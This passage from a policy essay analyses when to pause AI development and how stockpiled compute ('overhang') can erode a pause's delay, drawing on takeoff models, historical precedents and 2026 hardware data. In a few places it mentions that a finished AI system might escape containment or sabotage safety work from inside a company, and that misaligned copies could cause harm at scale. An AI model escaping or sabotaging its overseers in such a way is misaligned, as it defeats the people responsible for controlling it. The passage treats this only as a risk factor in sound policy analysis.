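This is consistent with Gan's preference for an early pause, because that pause would still come during takeoff, when AI can already do the coding for safety experiments. The disagreement is about pauses at the very end.

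### Holding back a finished system

At the end of a full-speed takeoff in Gan's scenario, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month. Pausing for a month at that point would carry roughly a 44 percent chance of catastrophe, even if safety research continued as usual. In Bostrom's model, a pause with a finished AGI does little more harm than a pause at any other time. He considers that near-AGI systems might make the world more dangerous, for example by spreading the ability to make biological weapons. But in the case he calculates, the yearly death rate only doubles, from 2.5 to 5 percent, which is less than a hundredth of Gan's hazard.

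Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about what a pause involves. Bostrom assumes a system that its developers have not released at scale and can study under controlled conditions. Gan assigns the same state hazard to all equally capable models, whether or not the company keeps them contained. If developers can reliably contain a finished system, a late pause is much safer than Gan estimates. If the system can escape or sabotage the work from inside the company, holding it back gives little protection, and Bostrom's windfall is much riskier to obtain.

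Gan's basic model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff ends, for example because an AI that is still under control at that point helps to align its successors. If the danger continues, knowledge gained late in takeoff also reduces the risk in later years, so a late delay is worth more.

### When Gan's model favours a later pause

Gan also tested the two conditions that favour an early pause. He let safety research become three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and let half of what researchers know at the start stop applying by then. The table shows the effect on a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety.

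| Safety productivity at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause comes at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

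Neither change alone moves the best date much. If all the knowledge carries over, a full year of intensive safety research at the start already removes almost nine tenths of later hazard, so more productive research could remove little more. Even if safety research became ten times as productive, as capability research does in the model, the best date to start would be only around month 6, and starting then would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

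The value of a short pause is more sensitive to safety productivity. If productivity triples and all knowledge carries over, a one-month pause at the usual safety share is most valuable at about month 11, when it reduces cumulative hazard by 0.129 instead of 0.117. One month of research falls far short of removing most of the danger, so the extra productivity still helps.

If productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, both effects make later research more useful. By month 9.2, a month of research produces about 22 percent more knowledge than it did at the start, and that knowledge has less time to go out of date, so about 39 percent more useful knowledge remains at any later stage. After that, the extra knowledge no longer makes up for the hazard that has already passed and the growing danger of pausing.

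Month 9.2 is still early by other measures. The company has covered only 18 percent of the capability range, and about 94 percent of the danger is still ahead. Gan's model therefore only partly supports Bostrom's view. It can support waiting for better AI models, but not for nearly finished ones.

A slower takeoff strengthens the case for waiting to pause. With a 36-month takeoff, the same two changes move the best start to month 26.1, and pausing then rather than immediately lowers the risk by about six percentage points instead of three. Nobody knows how long takeoff will last. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project with medians of 9 to 18 months, but they give a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.6 years in some versions and more than 15 years in others.

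A legal cap on the monthly hazard can also force a pause later than the safest date. If regulators set the cap at 0.15 a month in the 18-month scenario, with tripled productivity and half the early knowledge lost, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 comply. With an earlier pause, the hazard exceeds the cap when the final models arrive, because too much of what researchers learned has faded by then. With a later one, the company exceeds the cap before it stops. The best permitted pause leaves a risk of about 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best pause without a cap.

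### Whether early safety work carries over

The value of a pause depends more on whether safety work done on early systems still protects people from later ones than on when the pause happens. In Gan's scenario, losing half the knowledge from that early work raises the risk left after a year's pause from 15 to 31 percent. Choosing the best date for the pause offsets at most three percentage points of that increase.

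Some of today's safety work may lose its value if the leading approach to AI changes, as it has before. A few years before ChatGPT, many researchers thought the most likely route to AGI was to train agents from scratch in games and simulated environments. Such agents would have known little about what people want. Instead, the leading systems turned out to be language models, which learn a great deal about human preferences from text, and safety methods designed for game-playing agents no longer addressed them. General techniques for testing models or understanding their internal workings may remain useful through another such change better than fixes for one model's faults.

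Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2026 that current models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism but not a number that regulators can rely on. Amodei's claim also concerns only how fast researchers learn, and much of what they learn could still go out of date. It would be more useful for researchers to apply a safety method developed on one generation of models, unchanged, to the next and record how much of its effect remains. Repeating this over several generations would give a rough value for the loss that Gan had to assume.

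### Pausing too early or too late

Nobody will know exactly which month of takeoff they are in, and in Gan's model, starting a pause too late adds far more risk than starting it too early. When productivity triples and half of early knowledge is lost, starting the 12-month pause nine months too early raises the remaining risk from 27 to 30 percent, while starting it eight months too late raises it to about 69 percent. Someone unsure of the date should therefore lean towards an earlier pause.

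The model leaves out a political argument against pausing early. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would do more good. Rivals make this worse because they may limit the total delay to about a year, so a month used early is not available later. Bostrom's warning applies most strongly before takeoff, when the public sees little danger and safety researchers lack the systems they most need to study.

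Companies can also do more safety research early, without delaying any capability, by taking the compute from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) calculates the effect in the same 18-month scenario. If customers give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during takeoff, and the company concentrates the extra safety work near the beginning, a full-speed risk of 75 percent falls to 51 percent, and one of 25 percent falls to 14 percent. Because capabilities still arrive on their original dates, the company keeps the option of pausing later.

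## How unused computing power can take back the time gained

Chips that pile up during a pause can help developers make up some of the lost time afterwards. Researchers described a version of this problem in 2010, more than a decade before the public debate about pausing AI.

### Early arguments about surplus hardware

In October 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg spoke at a philosophy conference in Munich about the common prediction that cheap hardware would soon lead to human-level AI. Their paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), considered what would follow if software turned out to be the harder part. In a blog post summarising the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He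 took this as a sign that progress depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't match a thousand people working for ten.

If that is right, the date of the breakthrough affects how abrupt it is. If the right algorithms arrive early, when a human-level AI needs all the hardware a large project can afford, the project can't run more copies, so at first AI abilities can't grow faster than hardware does. If the algorithms arrive decades later, the available hardware far exceeds what one such AI needs, and developers can run many copies, or much faster ones, almost at once. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware overhang". He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth transition.

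He also thought a sharp transition was dangerous, because most societies would be unprepared and whoever moved first would be tempted to compromise on safety. One remedy he mentioned was to slow Moore's law, the historical doubling of computing power per dollar about every 18 months, though he doubted anyone would want to.

Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, made the same point about software arriving after hardware. *Why we need friendly AI* (2014) used the term "computing overhang" and described a scenario in which AI copies soon outnumber people. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a much wider audience the same year. He added that the size of the overhang depends on the size of the project. Someone whose AI runs on a personal computer could expand it a thousandfold for about a million dollars, while expanding a project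 that already fills a supercomputer would cost much more.

Bostrom was worried about fast hardware progress. When hardware improves quickly, programmers spend less time with each generation of machines, so the breakthrough is more likely to come when the machines are already well beyond the minimum it requires. He was not worried about pauses in research, but the same reasoning applies if research halts while chips keep improving, since programmers then spend no time on some generations.

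Bostrom expected a hardware overhang to leave people less time to adjust during the transition. It would also make a self-improving AI harder to contain, because the AI would need fewer machines, and it would reduce the advantage of large projects over small ones, which might be less careful. He saw a possible benefit in that a faster transition makes a single project more likely to end up in control, which could prevent conflict between several superintelligent powers. He still concluded, tentatively, that faster hardware progress was bad for humanity's prospects.

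### Three kinds of overhang

Today people use "compute overhang" for at least three different surpluses, and a pause affects them differently.

One kind of unused computing power is spare capacity for training. A participant in the forum discussion *Taboo “compute overhang”* proposed measuring it by how likely someone is to invent an algorithm for AGI before training runs reach the largest size that developers could quickly attain. A ban on large training runs adds to this spare capacity if chips keep getting cheaper. When the ban ends, developers can skip several model sizes and train one far larger than any that exists. Without the ban, they would have built the intermediate models first, and safety researchers could have found some of the faults while the models were too weak to do much damage.

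Another surplus is hardware that can run copies of a finished model. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term as having enough hardware for many powerful AI systems by the time the software for one exists. If a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run, the same chips can run 10,000 copies as soon as training ends. Those copies could do AI research, or cause harm in many places at once if the model is misaligned. If the software arrives while hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI would probably be costly and rare, and people would have longer to learn how it behaves.

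The last kind is efficiency gains nobody has found yet. LessWrong's *Computing overhang* describes new algorithms that use existing hardware far more efficiently than the old ones. AI might find such algorithms faster than people can. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated AI research could speed up progress enough to overcome diminishing returns, the tendency for each improvement to be harder to find than the last. These gains need no additional chips, so a limit on chip production wouldn't prevent them.

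The rules of a pause determine how many algorithmic improvements are left to discover when it ends. If all capability research stops, none are found until it resumes. If only large training runs stop, researchers can keep finding better algorithms in small experiments. That leaves fewer gains for AI to find suddenly, but it also lets developers do more with each chip they have stockpiled.

### The case for moving sooner

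OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, gave two reasons for preferring short timelines. Developers might find it easier to coordinate, and takeoff would probably be slower because the compute overhang would be smaller.

One reader of the essay objected that developers could still spend far more on compute over the next few years. If AGI arrived very soon, they would not yet have reached the limits of what they could buy, and the overhang would be "uncontroversially quite large". Another reader thought Altman was referring to improving hardware. If everyone stopped work on AGI for ten years, hardware might become so good that AGI could run on a small cluster, or even a laptop.

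The objection seems right about a sudden arrival of AGI in 2023. An overhang can consist of money that developers haven't yet spent as well as chips that have become cheaper, and Altman's argument neglects the money. His argument is stronger over a longer period if developers use the time to spend up to their limits, which reduces the surplus. It is also stronger if progress depends on a few large insights, because each year without the crucial insight adds hardware that developers can exploit once they have it. But many people in the field thought algorithms improved fairly steadily.

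Another commenter thought that faster progress had once been beneficial but had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In this commenter's view, the world would probably have been safer if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, because developers would have used up the easy gains earlier and would now be scaling up more slowly.

*Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the argument for speed. It accepts that rapid development might avoid a sudden jump if the smartest AIs always needed a large part of the world's hardware, but it calls racing ahead suicidal because researchers are too far from solving alignment. Someone can therefore believe in overhangs and still oppose speed if they think a few years of gradual progress wouldn't be enough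 to make superintelligence safe.

### Belrose's case against a pause

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in a 2023 essay that a pause would probably backfire. She expected it to make a fast takeoff more likely once it ended. She also expected alignment research to stall during the pause, because researchers would have no new models to test their theories on. If both are true, researchers would learn little during the pause and have less time to learn afterward.

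A critic who favoured an international moratorium agreed that pausing and then removing every limit would make a fast takeoff more likely, but said nobody was proposing this. The pause was supposed to last until stronger rules replaced it. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stopgap doesn't guarantee that permanent rules will follow. Their disagreement was about what governments would do at the end of a pause.

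Another contributor to the same debate thought the overhang might prevent the pause from ending. If governments expect that lifting the restrictions will cause a jump in capability, they may keep extending them, and each extension makes the eventual jump larger.

Belrose's main objection to a pause enforced worldwide was the risk of tyranny, not overhang. She put the chance that such a pause would lead to tyranny at 30 to 40 percent, and the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at only 1 to 2 percent. Her point about fast takeoff doesn't depend on these estimates, so people who find them implausible can still take it seriously.

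### How much time a company can recover

Gan's model of takeoff can be used to estimate how much of a delay stockpiled chips would cancel. Compute keeps doubling every six months during a pause, so after 12 months a company has four times as much and can do research twice as fast.

Compute grows during the 18 months of a full-speed takeoff, so the company does as much research in that time as its initial compute could support in about 32 months. (The extra speed from stronger models depends only on capability, so a pause doesn't change it.) After the pause, the company starts at twice the speed and keeps accelerating, so it does the same work in about 11.2 months. This is slightly more than half the original time because a shorter takeoff leaves less time for compute to grow further.

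The pause lasts a year, yet top-expert AI arrives only about 5.2 months late. For a pause of d months at the start of takeoff, the month T in which takeoff ends is given by:

**2^(T/12) = 2^(18/12) + 2^(d/12) − 1**

| Length of pause | Compute on resuming | Length of takeoff after the pause | Delay to top-expert AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4 times | 16.1 months | 1.1 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
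| 12 months | 4 times | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 16 times | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 64 times | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

The compute overhang never cancels the whole delay. Longer pauses preserve a larger share of it, about 60 percent for a three-year pause compared with 37 percent for a three-month one. But the three-year pause also shortens the takeoff from 18 months to less than four, which would leave very little time to react if something went wrong.

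The company gains most of its extra speed early in takeoff. After a one-year pause, it works twice as fast at the first milestone as it would have without the pause, but only about 35 percent faster at the last. It crosses the upper half of the capability range, where most of the danger lies, in about 2.1 months instead of 2.9.

These numbers depend heavily on how fast compute grows. If compute doubled every 12 months instead, and takeoff at full speed still lasted 18 months, a one-year pause would shorten takeoff to 13.6 months and delay its end by 7.6 months.

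The calculation also counts only stockpiled chips and assumes that the company learns nothing about capabilities during the pause. Any better algorithms found in small experiments would shorten takeoff further.

### What the lost months do to the risk

A shorter takeoff affects risk in two opposite ways. The company runs each dangerous model for less time, which lowers the state hazard, but it also does less safety research before the strongest models arrive. In Gan's model, the extra chips don't make up for the lost research, because the speed of safety research depends on its share of compute, not the amount.

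The next table compares these effects for a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, assuming the risk without a pause is 75 percent. A company that "resumes at the old pace" limits itself to the research compute it would have used without the pause. The last column assumes that the danger of each capability gain is proportional to how fast the company makes it.

| Safety research | Resumes at the old pace | Resumes with half its compute | Half its compute, and faster steps are more dangerous |
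|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves nothing | 76% | 70% | 78% |
| Stays at its usual 5 percent share | 40% | 52% | 59% |
| Takes over the research compute during the pause | 15% | 20% | 24% |

Gan reports the 40, 15 and 70 percent figures. He also reports the 20 percent figure, but for a pause that starts at month 1.5. A pause that starts at month 0 also gives about 20 percent. The other figures follow from his equations.

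The top row shows that a pause followed by a sprint lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even when safety research achieves nothing. Waiting a year with the first, fairly harmless model adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, while crossing the later levels faster subtracts 0.201. Pauses that start after month 12.8 raise the risk, because the company spends the year with a much more dangerous model.

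This result depends on Gan's assumption that a gain in capability carries the same step hazard however quickly the company makes it. He notes that catching up could add risk if the assumption is wrong. It may well be wrong, because a company that moves faster has less time to test each model before training the next, and governments have less time to respond to a failure. Under the assumption in the last column, a pause in which nobody learns anything raises the risk to about 78 percent. This is close to the situation Belrose fears.

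When safety research works, losing months of takeoff matters more than spending less time with dangerous models. With the usual safety share, the company gains 12 months of safety research during the pause but loses 6.8 months afterward. Resuming at full speed therefore leaves a risk of 52 percent instead of 40, which cancels about a third of the reduction the pause would otherwise achieve.

The pause is still worthwhile in both rows where safety research works, even if faster steps are more dangerous. How much researchers learn during the pause matters more than the overhang. On these numbers, Belrose's claim that alignment research would stall weakens the case for a pause more than her claim about a fast takeoff does.

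Safety research might also benefit from extra chips, for example if AI models came to do most of it. If safety research sped up as much as capability research, the shorter takeoff would produce as much safety knowledge as the original one. The company would then keep everything it learned during the pause, and the overhang would do much less harm.

### Resuming at the old pace

A company can avoid the compressed takeoff by limiting how much of its new compute goes to capability research. Before the pause, that research used half of the company's compute. A year later, its total compute has quadrupled, so one eighth of it is the same amount. Because compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a constant share of one eighth always gives the research as much compute as it would have had 12 months earlier without a pause. The company therefore reaches every milestone exactly 12 months late and finishes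 takeoff at month 30.

Partial restraint also helps by slowing takeoff. A company that resumes with a quarter of its compute in capability research finishes takeoff in 14.4 months, compared with 11.2 months if it uses half.

The risk also depends on how the company uses the compute it frees. The 15 percent figure applies if the spare compute serves customers. Gan calculates that the risk falls to 2 percent if the company puts all its compute into safety research during the pause, and afterwards all the compute that capability research doesn't need. Customers would then receive nothing until month 30 and would lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service. If the company instead spent 7.5 months on safety research alone, then gave 21 percent of its compute to capability research, 40 percent to safety and 39 percent to customers, the risk would be 8 percent and customers would lose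 4.1 percent of the five-year value. All these estimates depend on safety research being as productive as Gan assumes.

Restraint is technically simple, but the company has a strong reason to abandon it, because with half its compute in capability research it would finish at month 23.2, almost seven months earlier. The AI Futures Project has warned that compute left unused under an international agreement could produce a very fast takeoff when the agreement ends. An agreement that only bans research until a certain date would not prevent this. To keep progress at the old pace, the agreement would also need to limit compute for capability research throughout the following 18 months, with inspectors who can tell that research apart from safety work and customer service.

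## How large a compute overhang to expect

In Gan's model, a company's compute quadruples every year even while its capability research is paused, which is why the company later makes up more than half of a one-year delay. In reality, compute might grow more slowly during a pause, and developers might not be able to use all of it at once.

Zach Stein-Perlman described two extreme cases in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023). In one, progress has an underlying curve, and developers return to it soon after a pause ends, so even a two-year pause causes almost no lasting delay. In the other, progress resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays everything by two years. He thought the real outcome would fall between the two but didn't know where.

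The size of the overhang depends largely on whether chips keep getting better and more plentiful during the pause, and also on whether money was the limit on training runs. If a developer was already spending all it could on its largest run, its first run after the pause can be bigger only if chips have become cheaper or its budget has grown. New models bring in revenue, investors and talented staff, and they speed up research directly. A pause interrupts all of this, so Stein-Perlman thought a complete catch-up was less realistic than it first appears.

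Developers also learn by doing. A training run of 10^28 operations would probably go better if the same developer had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. One could gauge how much this matters by estimating how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained it in 2018. If it would have been much worse than GPT-4, a developer that skips several sizes after a pause will waste some of its extra compute.

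The danger from an overhang also depends on how the cap on training runs ends. If the cap stays in force and nobody can evade it, the size of the overhang makes no difference. The danger arises if the cap ends suddenly, for example because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a rival's breakthrough frightens the government into repealing it. If the government instead raises the cap in stages, developers use the surplus compute gradually.

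### Heninger's search for precedents

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar cases. He examined several hundred graphs from the 135 entries of the Performance Curve Database, most of which record a technology's cost and output over time, and from 21 case studies in an earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological progress. He looked for a clear trend, then a pause with an outside cause such as a war or a ban, then rapid growth back to the trend because some important input had kept improving. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

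The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and didn't resume in earnest until 1963. Engines kept improving, and the military developed jet engines, which private buyers couldn't easily get until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time, and record speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They didn't quite reach the pre-1939 trend before progress stopped again.

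Optical cables and particle accelerators don't show what happens when a government imposes a pause, because their slowdowns came from the technology itself. Progress in optical cables paused and then fully returned to its trend, which resembles an overhang on a graph, but the pause happened because the next generation of cables needed three design changes at once. Particle accelerators alternated between slow and fast progress as old designs reached their limits and new ones replaced them.

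Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Manufacturing in general improved a lot in those years, so brewers and distillers might have become much more efficient as soon as the ban ended. He couldn't find usable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

He answered "No" to the question in his title. He thought AI progress after a ban would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if the ban ended at all. Governments tend to extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent rules. In 1974, for example, American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the guidelines that followed a year later were stricter than the rules before the halt. A ban also discourages investors and students, and the students take longer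 to come back.

Several readers of the forum version, *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, were not convinced. One said all of Heninger's cases looked like good examples of overhangs. Heninger replied that they resembled overhangs but differed in important ways, and that he had left out hundreds of graphs that looked nothing like overhangs. Another reader saw an overhang in nuclear power, where engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. This reader expected that looser safety rules would lead to slow growth while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, then faster growth.

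The longest exchange was about warships. A naval treaty restricted battleship building until 1936, while aircraft kept improving. One reader calculated that American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War. Heninger found figures for total naval tonnage that seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for any other great power. He decided the figures were too unreliable to use, since some appeared to be wrong by a factor of ten. Another participant pointed out that the United States would have built a great many ships in a war with Japan whether or not there had been a treaty.

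Heninger's survey is weaker evidence than its several hundred graphs suggest, because only technologies that were paused from outside while a crucial input steadily improved can show whether such pauses lead to overhangs, and the survey doesn't give the number of these. The land speed record is the one clear case, and progress there caught up quickly but not completely. A commenter on the AI Impacts post also argued that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which a ban stops, whereas AI may depend on compute, which will keep getting cheaper. Heninger had partly anticipated this objection. Fast cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, but AI is a major market for graphics chips and the only one for Google's specialised AI chips, so a pause in AI should also slow progress in its hardware.

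### Whether chips would keep improving

Some defenders of pausing take Heninger's last point further and argue that if developers couldn't train larger models, chip makers would have less reason to design better chips or build more factories. Investors would put less money into data centres, and fewer people would enter the field. A sharp jump after a pause would be plausible if the pause held back only one of these inputs while the rest grew as usual. If it slowed them all, developers would have to rebuild them afterwards, and much of that work would have to happen in sequence.

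On this view, the first-order effect of a pause is to delay dangerous AI, and faster progress afterwards is a second-order effect. Second-order effects are sometimes larger, but anyone who opposes a pause for that reason should have to show that it is true of that particular pause. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in two years, an effective three-year pause delays it no matter how fast progress is afterwards.

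An overhang also does less harm if developers take a long time to use it up. If takeoff would have lasted two years without a pause, and developers need two years to use up the surplus after a pause, safety researchers lose none of their time with nearly dangerous models. They lose a lot of it only if developers can use up the surplus within months.

The usual reply is that chips would improve anyway, because chip makers would keep much of their market. Nvidia also sells chips for video games, and customers would still pay to use existing models. One opponent of pausing estimated that over three years, better chips would multiply the compute a given sum can buy by 64, better algorithms would add another factor of 64, and growing budgets a factor of 8. Together these would allow effective compute to jump by a factor of about 32,000.

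The factor of 64 for chips seems far too high. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, which is a factor of 2.2 over three years. Replacing 64 with 2.2 cuts the total to about 1,100. This would still be a very large jump, but most of it would depend on better algorithms and larger budgets. A pause that stopped all capability research would hold back algorithmic progress, and one that reduced developers' revenue would limit their budgets.

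Both sides have cited chip shortages as evidence. Defenders of pausing think the shortages show that manufacturers expand cautiously even in a boom, and would be more cautious still if the largest AI developers stopped buying. Their critics think factories can't expand any faster, and that other buyers would take the chips those developers stopped buying.

### Surpluses of money, chips and software

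The size of the overhang also depends on how developers achieved their earlier progress. Maxime Riché's *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* adds up three contributions to AI capability: the money developers spend on training, the computation each dollar buys, and the capability they get from each unit of computation. It measures each on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold gain in any of them counts the same. In the model, an explosive takeoff begins when the total reaches a fixed level, at which AI can do most cognitive work.

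Because that level is fixed, developers who spend more money reach it with less help from better chips and software. This leaves many software improvements undiscovered when takeoff begins. In Riché's model, this surplus is the most dangerous because it is the largest and the one the new AI researchers can use up fastest.

Extra spending also gives developers more of those researchers. If developers spend 100 times as much on training, they typically train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. The supercomputer that trained it can then run ten times as many copies. The copies partly duplicate one another's work, so Riché assumes that ten times as many do only about three times as much research.

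Riché compared a baseline with a case in which developers use up their spare spending capacity three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum takeoff speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of equivalent compute a year. Without the effect of the extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Riché set several of the model's parameters arbitrarily and calls the numbers illustrative, so only the direction of the change deserves much weight. If spending would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway, spending more now doesn't change takeoff speed.

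The model counts against Altman's argument that arriving sooner means a smaller overhang, at least if developers arrive sooner by spending more. As Riché intended, it also counts against a pause that mainly stops software research. But the same reasoning supports capping training runs while leaving software research alone, provided the cap is still in force when takeoff begins.

One reader objected that the surplus of money doubles every couple of years as the world spends more on AI chips, whereas Riché assumes it is fixed. Spending more today therefore leaves the surplus less time to grow. Riché agreed to see whether this could be added to the model.

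The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* argues that developers probably can't avoid an overhang by moving quickly. Even if the first very capable AI needed a large share of the world's computers, it might soon discover algorithms and chip designs that let a thousand AIs run thousands of times faster than human thought. The supplement says there is much room for greater efficiency, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. The chips freed after training add to the surplus. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about eight.

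The supplement also accuses Altman of inconsistency, because he argued in 2023 for moving before hardware piled up and then rushed to build far more of it. This is a fair complaint about Altman, but it doesn't refute his argument. The point about efficiency matters more, because if a large overhang will exist anyway, a pause does harm only by making it somewhat larger.

### Spare capacity in 2026

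By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined power of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI estimates that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million H100s was in operation. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the computing power in operation worldwide.

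The other half was already in use, running recommendation systems for social media, smaller language models, image generators and cloud customers' workloads. Demand has since grown so fast that hourly chip rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that frontier labs feared they had spent too little on compute, or had failed to secure the electricity, chips and data centres they needed. Memory chips are also scarce. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* describes AI companies buying so much of the world's supply that other manufacturers face higher prices and delayed products.

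Very few chips are therefore idle, but there can still be an overhang, because developers can move chips from serving customers to training, or outbid other users for them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models, which holds the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If a pause ended suddenly, a well-funded developer could expand in the same way.

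Developers can't keep expanding like this for long. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading labs that hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world's total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80 percent within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, and that spending is already close to $1 trillion a year.

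New computing capacity is slow to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, data centres that use more than a gigawatt of power typically take several years. A site in Abilene, Texas, was due to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after construction began, and Meta's larger Hyperion cluster is likely to take four or five. A major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years.

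Because of these lead times, companies will already be building much of the hardware due in the next year or two when a pause begins, and they are unlikely to abandon half-finished data centres. A fall in investment would therefore reduce the overhang much more in a five-year pause than in a one-year pause. Half of the American data centres planned for 2026 were reportedly late or cancelled, but this may not mean that less hardware is on the way. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, argues that almost all of those projects were speculative and hadn't begun construction.

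Gigawatt data centres also take a long time to build, so for the first year or two after a pause ends, developers have to work mostly with what already exists or is nearly finished.

### An estimate for a two-year pause

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough calculation of how much compute would pile up. The world's AI compute tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, so buyers added about 13 million that year. Suppose that each dollar buys 30 percent more computing power every year, that nobody retires old chips, and that a developer keeps its share of the world's compute. Suppose also that without a pause the developer's compute would have quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's recently did.

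| Yearly spending on AI chips during the pause | World compute after two years | Usual growth available at once |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 70 percent a year | 5.7 times | 15 months |
| Stays at the 2025 level | 3 times | 9.5 months |
| Falls at once to half that level | 2 times | 6 months |
| Stops | No change | None |

The last column shows how many months of its usual compute growth the developer could regain immediately. It would need to regain all 24 to return to its old curve, and zero means that progress resumes where it stopped. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been rising by about 70 percent a year, so the top row describes a pause that doesn't affect investment. For a two-year pause on training alone, an outcome between the top two rows seems most likely, because much of the hardware would already be under construction and customers would still be paying for existing models.

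Even if spending never rose above its 2025 level, developers would recover a good part of the lost compute growth, because 2025 spending was already high. The estimate leaves out any algorithms that researchers discover during the pause, which would make the jump larger, and the experience developers would miss by not training the intermediate models, which would make it smaller. A developer that outbid its competitors for chips could expand by more than the table shows.

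In Gan's model, the delay from a pause depends on the same assumptions. If spending stayed flat, compute would grow by a factor of 1.9 during a 12-month pause instead of 4. If compute growth then returned to its usual rate, the pause would delay top-expert AI by about 8.7 months instead of 5.2.

### Which limits store up compute

A fixed cap on training runs creates the largest compute overhang, because it blocks large training runs but not chip production. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide cap of this kind, which authorities would enforce by controlling chips, computing clusters and supply chains. Under such a cap, revenue from existing models would still pay for new hardware, which could later train much larger models.

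The next table applies the calculation above to two-year limits. The range for the caps extends from flat spending on chips to growth of 70 percent a year. The surplus is how much larger a developer's biggest run could become on the day the limit ends, if it was already as large as the developer could make it when the limit began.

| Limit | Growth in world compute | Growth allowed in the largest run | Surplus at the end |
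|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap on training runs | 3 to 5.7 times | None | 3 to 5.7 times |
| Cap that doubles every year | 3 to 5.7 times | 4 times | None to 1.4 times |
| Chip production held at its 2025 rate | 2.3 times | 2.3 times | None |
| Chip production stopped | None | None | None |

A cap that rises in stages, about as fast as the world's compute, leaves little or no surplus, so nobody gains much by breaking it or suddenly repealing it. Stein-Perlman advised governments to think about what follows a cap before they impose one. He preferred a gradually rising cap, or safety audits of training runs, to a fixed cap that expires.

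If a fixed cap has already stored up a surplus, governments can still release it slowly by raising the cap gradually. Suppose that after two years developers could train models 5.7 times larger than the cap allows, and that the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year from then on. Raising the cap at the same rate would never reduce the surplus, but raising it fourfold a year, roughly the pace at which OpenAI's compute grew before the pause, would use up the surplus in about three years. Developers would still catch up, but safety researchers would get to study the intermediate models on the way.

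Stein-Perlman doubted that a cap on compute would push researchers to find far more efficient methods, because developers already have every reason to look for them, and some are discovered or become worthwhile only at larger scales. Some people worry that a cap would have this effect, and that the new methods would become dangerous once larger runs were legal again. Stein-Perlman was not very confident in his view, and a government that imposes a cap should check whether small models are improving faster than before.

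Limits on chip production don't store up compute, but how quickly growth restarts afterwards depends on what the government limits. If it prevents companies from building new factories, they will need about two years or more to expand once the limit ends. If it only holds down the output of existing factories, idle production lines could return to full speed much sooner. Chip designers may also have better designs ready by then, so the first new chips could be considerably more powerful than the previous ones.

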